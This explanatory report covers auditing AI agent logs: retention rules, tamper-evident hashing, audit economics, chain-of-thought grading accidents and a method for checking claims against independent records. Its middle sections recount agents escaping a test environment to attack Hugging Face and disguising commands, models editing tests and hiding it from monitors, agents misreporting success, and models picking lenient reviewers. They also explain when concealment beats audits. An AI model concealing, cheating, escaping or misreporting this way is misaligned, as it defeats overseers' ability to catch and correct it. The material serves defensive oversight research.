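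### How long to keep a log

Required retention periods vary widely, and many are short.

| Source of the period | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Logs held by the company that supplies a high-risk system | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Logs held by the organization that uses the system | At least six months |
| Good laboratory practice rule | Studies supporting an application to FDA | Usually two years after approval or five after submission, whichever is shorter |
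| Part 11 | Audit trails | At least as long as the record |
| OpenAI's default for developers in 2025 | Inputs and outputs it kept to monitor for abuse | Up to 30 days |

The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Both articles are among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. OpenAI's 30-day retention period was normally a maximum, but providers can change such defaults or agree different terms with a customer.

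A six-month retention period would have been too short in the Tentamus case, because FDA's inspectors arrived almost two years after the first report on the contaminated sample. If the laboratory had deleted all three reports after six months, the inspectors could not have seen that the result had changed.

The invoice run could have the same problem. Suppose it was on April 1 and the bookkeeper finds the discrepancy in January, while preparing the annual accounts. A model provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy of the log by early May, and an operator that keeps logs for six months would have deleted its own in October. The bookkeeper still has the email with the wrong total, but can't tell from it whether the agent failed to open the twelfth invoice or never received it.

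An operator should therefore set the retention period by how late disputes tend to arise, and suspend deletion as soon as it learns of an incident. It should keep corrections, summaries, decryption keys and anything else an auditor needs to understand an entry for as long as it keeps the entry. The operator may also go out of business before the period ends. The laboratory rule requires a testing facility that closes to transfer its records to the study's sponsor, and a company that runs agents for customers could include a similar arrangement in its contracts.

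### When new software rejects honest old entries

Software updates can make a log look tampered with. Suppose a harness calculates each hash from the tool's name, the time and the content, and an update adds an approval field. If the new software includes that field when it checks old entries, it will calculate different hashes, and every old entry will fail the check.

waxseal's project page reports that this happened to a production system, which it doesn't name. It also describes a related failure in August 2026 in beads, a tool that stores agents' memories. The developers accidentally released a change to the database format. When they returned to the earlier software, it couldn't read the new format and refused to work. The only way around the refusal switched off the safety check completely.

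waxseal avoids the first problem by calculating the chain from six fixed fields, one of which is the hash of the content. Designers can then change the format of the content without affecting the chain. Another of the six identifies the format of the fields themselves, so the software checks each old entry under the rules that applied when it was written. If the software doesn't recognize a format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" and not as broken.

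This avoids a false accusation, but an auditor shouldn't treat "unverifiable" as a pass, because somebody who altered an entry might also give it an unknown format label, hoping for the milder verdict. The auditor needs software that can read the format to settle the question, so the operator should keep old versions of the checking program for as long as it keeps the logs. The operator should also lodge a checkpoint before each format change and record the change as an entry. If it converts old entries to the new format, it should keep the originals too, because the old hashes and checkpoints match only those.

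## Keeping agents from writing for the reader

A complete, sealed and carefully preserved log may still mislead because its author wrote it with a reader in mind. Human record-keepers have long done this. Agents may do it because they expect someone to check their work, or because training rewarded text that looked good to a grader, the software that scores a model's attempts.

### How people write when they expect a reader

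Patent lawyers commonly advise inventors to avoid certain words in their notebooks. US law doesn't allow patents on obvious inventions, so an inventor who calls a step "obvious" gives an opponent a useful quotation, and "abandoned" can suggest that the inventor gave up on the idea. The advice does little harm when it leads an inventor to record a yield of 4% instead of writing "failure", since the number is more informative. But an inventor who leaves out a doubt for the same reason makes the notebook less useful to anyone who later needs to know what went wrong.

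In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court considered whether a railroad could use in its defense a statement that its train engineer gave two days after a crossing accident. The engineer had died before the trial. A federal law allowed records made in the regular course of business as evidence, and the railroad routinely took such statements. The Court did not find that the engineer had lied, but it excluded the statement because, unlike a payroll, it was mainly useful in lawsuits and not in running the railroad.

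An agent's log contains both kinds of record. The model needs the script's output to choose its next step, so an error in that entry would probably disrupt the work. Nothing in the run depends on the final report, which the agent writes only for the user.

People sometimes do better work when they expect a reader. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, used to tape its meetings so that staff could prepare the minutes, and most members believed staff then erased the tapes. In late 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to analyze what members said before and after the change. Because the Federal Reserve changed other practices at about the same time, the paper also compares newer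 members with experienced ones, who had less need to build a reputation.

The newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly, since they covered more topics and used more data when discussing the economy. They also conformed more and took less part in debate. The benefits seem to have outweighed the drawbacks, judging by the study's measure of influence. The transcripts were verbatim both before and after 1993, but the discussion they recorded became more guarded.

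### Agents that expected an audit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models, running as agents, could exploit software security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, explain that many of the agents already had the answers to their tasks. They kept attacking because they wanted to defeat a check on how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check, but a published description of the test had led the agents to expect one.

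Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board and about 700 joined an attack. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their commands. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The agents were apparently trying to fool a scorer that they thought would read their commands, but they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning text. Hochberg therefore cautions that the incident doesn't show that training against a monitor had taught them to hide their plans.

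The agents had little reason to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, so an agent that honestly gave up would get no credit. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which would also leave them with no credit.

### How more auditing can produce better concealment

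The economists Gans and Holden model the problem as a game between an AI provider and an agent. The provider moves first, setting the agent's training objective, the chance that each kind of audit will examine a run, and the size of the sanction, which for a model means a loss of reward. The agent knows the odds but not whether an auditor will examine its run. It either does the task in an authorized way or breaks the rules, and if it breaks them, it decides how much to conceal. Some agents have more to gain from a violation than others.

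In a simplified version, an agent's expected payoff from a violation is

g − c − a × d × s

where g is what it gains, c is the cost of concealment, a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit finds the evidence, and s is the sanction. Authorized work pays zero.

Suppose one agent gains 3 from a violation and another gains 6. The sanction is 10. An audit finds 90% of unconcealed violations, but an agent can reduce that rate to 20% by spending 2 on concealment.

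| Agent and choice | Payoff if auditors examine 20% of runs | Payoff if they examine 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3, violates openly | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Gains 3, conceals | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gains 6, violates openly | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Gains 6, conceals | 3.6 | 2.8 |

When auditors examine 20% of runs, both agents violate openly. At 60%, the first agent does better by following the rules and the second by concealing its violations. Concealment becomes worthwhile once the audit rate passes 2 ÷ (0.7 × 10), or about 29%.

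At the lower audit rate, 100 runs by each agent produce 200 violations, of which auditors catch 36, or 18%. At the higher rate, the same number of runs produces 100 violations, of which they catch 12. The extra auditing reduced misconduct, and undetected violations fell from 164 to 88. But an operator who saw only the number caught would think misconduct had fallen by two thirds, when it had fallen by half. The remaining violations are also harder to find, since an audit of one now detects it 20% of the time instead of 90%. Gans and Holden show that the harm to third parties from each remaining violation can rise too.

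Economists have studied similar efforts by people to avoid detection. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that when offenders can spend money to avoid being caught, the highest possible fine isn't always the best one. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) criticizes the theory of law enforcement for still largely ignoring such efforts.

### When rare audits are enough

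A person's wealth limits how large a fine can usefully be, but a provider can choose any number as the sanction in a training objective. In the example, a sanction of 10 can't deter the second agent even if auditors examine every run, because concealment still yields 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. With a sanction just above 400, auditing 5% of runs would deter both agents.

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent only if some evidence survives concealment. Suppose instead that spending 2 lets an agent erase all the evidence. The agents then gain 1 and 4 from a concealed violation, whatever the audit rate or sanction. Both violate, including the agent that the 60% audit rate had deterred. The provider could make erasure cost more than 6 or offer a reward of more than 4 for stopping honestly. It could also keep a copy of the log that the agent can't reach, so that an audit can still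 find evidence.

The agent must also be unable to learn in advance which runs auditors will examine. If the second agent can find out by giving up 1 unit of payoff, it can violate openly in the runs that nobody will check. At an audit rate of a, its expected payoff is 6 × (1 − a) − 1, which is positive until the audit rate reaches about 83%. A larger sanction makes no difference, because the agent behaves well whenever an audit is coming. An operator can prevent this by choosing which runs to audit after they end, for instance with a public random number generated afterward. An outsider could also use that number to confirm that the operator did not choose only the runs it wanted examined.

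The model does not establish whether training can make an agent respond to a very large sanction as intended. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a sanction on paper does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its options. Hochberg adds that a fine increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating, and can remove concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine needed is more than 8.7 times the reward. Such a fine would be hard for a developer to set because the amount needed depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

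### Rewarding reasoning text for looking clean

An agent can learn to conceal cheating without anticipating an audit. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn more reward more likely. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning text admits to cheating, the agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without admitting it. Training may favor concealment if honest work is harder.

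Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. While training one of the company's most advanced models on coding tasks, they found it had learned two ways to pass tests without doing the work. A monitor caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning text and 60% when it couldn't.

They then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks, with and without a penalty on its reasoning text. The model was instructed not to edit the tests, but the software allowed it to. To measure cheating without relying on the reasoning text, the researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests with the model's edits but failed after they undid those edits.

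Without the penalty, the model cheated more and more, and by halfway through training a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model wrote reasoning about plausible repairs and which files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass.

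A developer without the separate measure of cheating would have seen only that the warnings had stopped. The penalty helped early in training, but the researchers doubt that developers could recognize when it starts to teach concealment, because most real tasks have no such measure. Hochberg similarly argues that if concealed cheating is very rare at first, a penalty can seem to work for some time before the cheating spreads.

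The penalized model's cheating was simple and visible to anyone who looked at its edits. Baker and colleagues note that more complex cheating may be harder without written reasoning, but they expect this difficulty to lessen as models improve.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it, because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes one can affect the other. If a grader rewards confident final reports that mention no problems, the model may start to reason in the same tone. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that researchers have observed this spillover from outputs to reasoning.

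Baker and colleagues list several other indirect pressures. Users may see a summary of the reasoning and choose the answer they prefer, which rewards reasoning that makes a good summary. A penalty on long reasoning saves money but may lead the model to write down less of its thinking. Fixing only the training-task flaws that the monitor reveals can also have an effect, because the model can still earn rewards by exploiting flaws it doesn't mention. Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened in their own training runs.

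An operator that never trains a model can create a similar pressure by how it chooses one. Suppose a company tries two models on its invoices for a month and keeps the one whose logs contain fewer admitted errors. If one model writes that an invoice wouldn't open and the other silently leaves it out, the company will keep the second. A better test would be to plant some unreadable invoices and count how many each model reports.

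### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both discovered that they had mistakenly exposed reasoning text to some of their graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed reasoning text to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, most of them near the end of its training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether staff should avoid doing so.

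Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the 8% error. If 8% of episodes have a fault, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one, though the reviewer has to know what to look for. A sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of including a case of the smaller error. For rare faults, Redwood suggests that a better test is to change only the reasoning text in an attempt and see whether the grader's score changes.

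The evidence of actual damage is unclear. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He thinks spillover contributed more than the accidents did, because the models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their output and sometimes do their thinking in the output.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to scan its past training runs and found that graders had received reasoning text during the training of several of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

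OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had raised about using the models. The remaining concern was about statements too rare to affect the scores. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those, it would mark down about 15 attempts in every million. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that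 training had suppressed this kind of statement at roughly 3%.

Even in that case, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. But the developer would lose evidence of goals that the agent had not yet acted on, which they would want to know about before releasing the model.

A very small effect can matter because developers train models on so much text. The comparison of graders could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores. If the training run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed it might have, that would mean up to 1.5 billion tokens of training under this pressure. OpenAI had run experiments with more affected samples than any released model had, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The pressure may affect rare admissions of bad intentions differently.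 The reviewer also noted that OpenAI's post would not persuade readers who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively.

### What models can do when they want to hide something

Training can change a model's reasoning text, and a model might also change it on purpose. Researchers from several universities and OpenAI measured models' ability to control their reasoning text with CoT-Control, a set of more than 14,000 test tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that when the reasoning text was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled it only 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%.

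Low scores are reassuring about deliberate control, but a model that can't rewrite its reasoning on request may still have learned in training never to mention certain things. The scores may also soon be out of date, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had better control than its predecessor.

A model can also influence which reader it gets. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models could choose their own monitor. When choosing between an AI and a human, models that picked the AI said it was more efficient and less of a burden, and played down how serious their misbehavior was. The researchers then offered four options: an AI and a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer. The models switched between the AI and the junior reviewer and rarely chose the stricter ones, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. This suggests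 they were looking for leniency rather than efficiency. An agent should therefore have no say in who reviews its log.

Models differ in how willing they are to conceal cheating, even when they cheat about equally often. In the coding tests in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Kimi K3 cheated about as often as Qwen but clearly explained the conflict with its instructions in 84% of the cases where it cheated. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it. An operator that tests only whether a model cheats won't learn how likely the model is to admit it.

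### Keeping graders away from reasoning text

The most direct protection is to keep reasoning text out of anything that affects the reward. OpenAI applies this rule to its misalignment monitors. According to Hochberg, attempts that the monitors flag keep their rewards and stay in the training data, because lowering the rewards could teach models to conceal.

Companies may have to give up some gains in capability to keep reasoning text informative. Early in training, the model that Baker and colleagues penalized was more capable than the unpenalized one and no more likely to cheat. They call giving up such gains a "monitorability tax." A company under competitive pressure may not want to give them up, and customers have no easy way to find out whether it has.

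The accidents also show that a written policy isn't enough. A developer can check its graders automatically with Redwood Research's test, but it still has to handle spillover, and new models may also learn habits from the outputs of older ones. Redwood thinks these pressures may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns outsiders against focusing too heavily on the accidents.

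An operator that uses a hosted model can't enforce any of this, but it can ask the provider which models had their reasoning graded and how much of the training was affected, and keep the answer with the log. If the operator fine-tunes a model on its own data, it should apply the same rule to its graders.

### Separating the working record from the report

Companies push agents to write acceptable reasoning partly because users may see it, including any dangerous information it contains. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and showing users a summary written by a separate model. The summary can be polite and follow company policy without changing how the agent reasons.

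The original record can then still contradict the report, as it did in the planted-file tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user only that it had converted the tests. If a company had trained that agent to make its reasoning as presentable as its reports, the reasoning might not have included that admission.

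Separating the report from the working record doesn't make the report more honest. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. The researchers could tell because they recorded every action in a place the agents couldn't reach. Most users will read only the report, so someone has to compare it with the working record, at least for a random sample of runs.

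User ratings can also train an agent to write its reasoning for the reader. If users rate summaries of the reasoning and the company trains on those ratings, the agent will be rewarded for reasoning whose summaries users like. The company can reduce this risk by collecting ratings only on the result of the task, but training on outputs would still influence the reasoning.

### Rewarding a separate honest report

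A developer can also reward an agent for admitting a problem. In work on "confessions" published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a model to write a report after its answer stating whether it had followed its instructions. A grader scored the report only for honesty. An admission did not lower the answer's score, so the model could admit to cheating and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* describes a related method that trains agents to flag their own misbehavior while they work. In 15 environments unlike those used in training, it significantly reduced the number of harmful actions that succeeded undetected. It also outperformed monitors about as capable as the agents. Neither method helps with mistakes that the agent doesn't notice. A grader that can't establish what happened may also reward a convincing confession over a true one.

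A separate difficulty is deciding how much to reward an agent for admitting that a task is impossible. Hochberg analyzes this with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Passing a test earns 1. The effort of cheating subtracts 0.05, and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and an agent that is caught loses its reward. The expected net reward is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for open cheating and 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 for concealed cheating. If giving up earns nothing, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it worse than giving up.

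Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.7 for a report that the task is impossible, but no reward if a check finds the report false. The table shows the expected rewards for different levels of checking.

| Agent's estimate that the task is impossible | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Report, no checks | Report, 19% checked | Report, 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
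| 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without checks, the agent gives up on a task that it is 80% sure it can solve. If the developer checks 19% of reports, the agent works on that task and reports the more doubtful ones. But if the developer checks half of the reports, an agent that is 50% sure it can solve the task does best by cheating and concealing it, because the penalty for an honest mistake about whether the task is possible is too high.

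In practice, the developer won't know the right level of checking, since it depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses. Hochberg's model also assumes that the checks are never wrong. A developer could reduce the problem by not penalizing mistaken reports that were reasonable given what the agent knew, though somebody would have to judge what was reasonable. Removing the flaw that makes cheating worthwhile avoids these calculations, but it works only for flaws the developer has found.

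After the July incident, OpenAI began expanding its graders to also reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The invoice agent could similarly earn full credit for reporting eleven totals and one unreadable file. If its score depends only on delivering a total for twelve invoices, its training favors the false report.

### Limiting what agents learn about the reader

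An agent can tailor its log to a reader more easily if it knows what the reader looks for. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites evidence that models can behave differently when they believe someone is observing them. An auditor who reads only the logs of obvious tests may therefore misjudge ordinary runs.

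An operator can keep the monitor's instructions, the auditors' past reports and the list of runs for review out of files and tools the agent can access. It can also run a second monitor that isn't used in training or to choose between models. If the usual monitor reports fewer problems over time but the second one doesn't, the agent may have learned to avoid the first. Hochberg proposes a test of this kind, but the developer must know how well each monitor detects open cheating and how often it raises false alarms.

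Secrecy has drawbacks. Other people need to examine a monitor's instructions to find its mistakes, but anything the operator publishes may end up in a later model's training data. An agent that doesn't know about audits also can't be deterred by them. In Gans and Holden's model, the agent should know how often audits happen and the loss an audit imposes on it, but not which runs will be audited.

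An agent may also guess wrongly if nobody tells it how its work will be checked. The July agents tried to disguise their commands because of a check that did not exist. An operator could tell its agents that it keeps a copy of the log that they can't change, and that they lose nothing by reporting an unfinished task. Both statements have to be true, because agents may be able to tell if they aren't.

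## Checking a log against a claim

An auditor seldom has to decide whether a log is trustworthy in general. More often, somebody has said something about an agent in a contract, a sales document or an incident report, and the auditor has to find out whether it is true. Accountants have an established method for testing such statements, and Zhao adapts it to agents. With the reasoning text added, the work has six steps:

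1. Fix the claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records it requires, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.
2. Obtain the records.
3. Verify their signatures, hash chains and checkpoints.
4. Compare the log with an independent record in both directions.
5. Read the reasoning text for leads.
6. Report that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

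### Rewriting a claim so that records can settle it

In Zhao's constructed case, a firm's agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test this claim as written, because it gives no time period and "approves" could mean anything from signing a form to clicking a button in a chat window.

The firm has two sources of records besides the agent's own log. An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved them. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and calculates a hash of each attachment. Zhao uses these records to rewrite the claim.

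| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a grant must name the email's recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from March 1 to 31, 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
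| Decision rule | One authenticated violation contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every email and that each one complied |

The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a single approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who also worries about what the agent writes in the body of an email should object at this stage.

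Agreeing on the rule first stops either side from changing what the claim means after seeing the records. Accountants do something similar under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than financial accounts. Before taking on the work, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log.

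### Five states of the evidence

Zhao considers five situations the auditor might face.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings only, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | Undecidable for the whole claim |
| Email tx-19: all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the grant log shows an approval three seconds before the agent sent the email | This email complied |
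| Email tx-23: the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it | This email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim |
| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email: the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for this email |

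The settings show what the agent could do. They include an approval step, but that doesn't show whether anyone used it in March.

The agent's log for tx-23 attributes the confirmation to a user called Alvarez, at 15:40:05 on March 6. P-7 requires a grant, but this confirmation was recorded by the agent's own interface, so the email broke P-7. A customer who had read only the firm's original sentence might well accept the confirmation as approval. The verdict doesn't establish whether Alvarez wanted the agent to send the email or who is legally responsible.

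The finding against tx-23 also depends on the grant log being complete for the period when somebody could have approved the email. If the lost hour had fallen within that period, it might have contained the missing grant, and the auditor could not have reported a violation. For tx-31, the lost hour does fall within the approval period, so the auditor cannot report a violation. The auditor should still report the lost hour as a record-keeping failure, because otherwise an operator could benefit from losing its logs.

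An auditor has to compare the two logs in both directions. Each of the three entries in the agent's log could match a delivery, so only a search that starts from the gateway's log would reveal the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have told whether this one came from the agent or a person. Zhao recommends that an auditor who reports "undecidable" also name the record that would have settled the question, so that the operator can start keeping it.

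Verifying the seals could not have exposed the omission, and no outside party held a checkpoint that would show whether the operator had rewritten the log.

### Why one exception is enough

The claim is about every email, so a single email without a grant makes it false. Once the auditor has established the facts about tx-23, they can reach a verdict on the claim without resolving tx-31 or the fourth email.

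Supporting a claim takes much more work. Suppose the gateway delivered 400 of the agent's emails in March and the auditor has matched 399 of them to grants. If the records don't show whether the last one had a grant, the auditor can't determine whether they all did. The auditor also needs a reason to believe that the agent sent no emails beyond those 400.

An operator might find this harsh, since 399 approvals out of 400 is a good record. It could instead claim that at least 99% of the emails had a grant. One violation would not contradict that claim, but the operator would have to admit publicly that it expects some violations.

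### Two histories with the same log

An agent's own log can never support the claim by itself, however well the operator seals it. Zhao proves this with a model that rests on these main assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.
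- A sound decision rule reports "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the agent sent emails *a* and *b* in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. In a second history, it also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log has the same two entries in both histories, so its hashes, signatures and checkpoints are the same too. A rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

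The same argument applies to a log of any length, because the agent could always have committed one more violation without logging it. An independent record helps only if it would show the extra email. The gateway would list *c*, which proves that the email went out. The auditor would then need the complete grant log to show that nobody had approved it.

Approvals have the same problem. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a person approved an email, the log could be identical even if nobody had approved it.

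Real harnesses can break the first assumption, as Dai and colleagues showed when they made aider log a test run that never took place. A party that can invent entries has even more ways to mislead. The possibility of invented entries slightly weakens the case against tx-23, where the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender, but an operator has little reason to invent evidence of its own violation.

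The assumption about independent writers is more questionable. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the gateway. A manager checking the agent's team can reasonably treat those teams as independent, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm can't. Even an accurate gateway log can't support the claim if the agent can bypass the gateway, for example by opening a personal webmail account in a browser.

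Zhao has not tried the method on real logs, but suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### How many actions to check

Sampling is usually unnecessary because a program can compare two complete logs. It helps when each comparison takes a person's time, for example when the auditor has to telephone recipients.

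Suppose the log omits 1% of the agent's actions, and the auditor draws *n* actions at random from an independent record that lists all of them. The chance that every action drawn has a log entry is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one omission is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This first reaches 95% at 299 draws.

| Share of actions missing from the log | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
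| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who samples the agent's log can find entries for things that did not happen, but cannot find omitted actions, because the sample contains only logged actions.

A sample can disprove a claim about every email, but it provides little support for one. If 299 draws reveal no omissions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log omits less than 1% of actions. In a month with 10,000 emails, the log could still be missing nearly 100 entries, and one unapproved email among them would make the firm's claim false. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing email among 10,000, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of them.

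The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws each action separately. Omissions may be concentrated in a few runs, as they were with SWE-agent. An auditor might check 300 actions by picking 30 runs and checking ten actions in each. If all the omissions are in 2% of the runs, there is only about a 45% chance that the 30 include at least one of those runs.

### Reading the reasoning text for leads

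By this stage the auditor knows which emails went out and which had grants, and reasoning text may help explain the exceptions. Suppose that just before sending tx-23, the agent wrote that Alvarez had clicked "confirm", so it could go ahead. This would suggest that the agent mistook the click for permission. The auditor could then check what the chat window had told Alvarez, look for other emails that followed a click, and read the agent's instructions about grants.

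The gateway and the grant log are the evidence that the email went out and that Alvarez approved it. The model's words would not prove either fact. They might not include the real reason either, because a model's answer can be fixed before it writes any reasoning, and the written reasoning often omits what influenced the answer.

An auditor can also use reasoning text to find records that nobody thought to request. If the model wrote that an attachment was too large and that it would share a download link instead, the auditor should ask for the file-sharing service's log. If that log shows no upload, the agent may simply have dropped the plan.

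Reading the reasoning after the comparison is safer because a fluent explanation can make weak evidence look stronger. The AI readers in *Hearsay* often overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, and a human auditor could make the same mistake.

### Tracing an action to its source

An auditor may also need to know where part of an action came from. In the invoice run, the $18,240 figure came from the script's output. The statement that the agent had totalled all twelve invoices matches the number of invoices in the person's request but contradicts that output. These connections are easy to see in a log of seven entries, but in a long log the same figure may appear hundreds of times, and the rule behind an action may share no words with the action.

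Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, describe a tool for such searches. The auditor gives it an action, the log up to that point and a question in ordinary language. It returns the step where the answer first appeared and the later steps that carried it forward. The question matters because different parts of an action can have different sources. In one example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's request.

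An auditor usually can't inspect the inner workings of a hosted model, so the tool uses three small models that anyone can download as stand-ins:

1. It describes an alternative action without the part in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number.
2. It measures how strongly each word-sized fragment of the log affects a small model's choice between the real action and the alternative. It then gives more weight to fragments related to the question, using the score *w* = *a* × exp(*R*/τ). Here *a* is the fragment's effect on the choice, *R* is its similarity to the question, and a smaller τ makes similarity count for more.
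3. Each small model ranks the steps in the log by these scores. If all three put the same step first, the tool names that step as the source. Otherwise, another language model chooses from the steps that at least one of them ranked in its top three.

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 questions about which policy lay behind an action, where a value came from, how an error spread, and what led to unsafe behavior. On the questions in their main test, the tool found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model they tried. Since the tool is wrong more than a third of the time, an auditor should use its answers only to decide where to look.

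Even a correct trace covers only the visible history. It can show that the reservation number appeared in the customer's request before the agent used it, but not what happened inside the model.

### What a US court would ask

If a dispute reaches a US federal court, a judge may have to decide whether to admit the log as evidence. The rule against hearsay may keep it out, because that rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true.

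Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception to the rule against hearsay for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied its information, at or near the time. The business must also have kept the record as part of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness can establish these conditions in person or in a written certification. The opposing party can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy.

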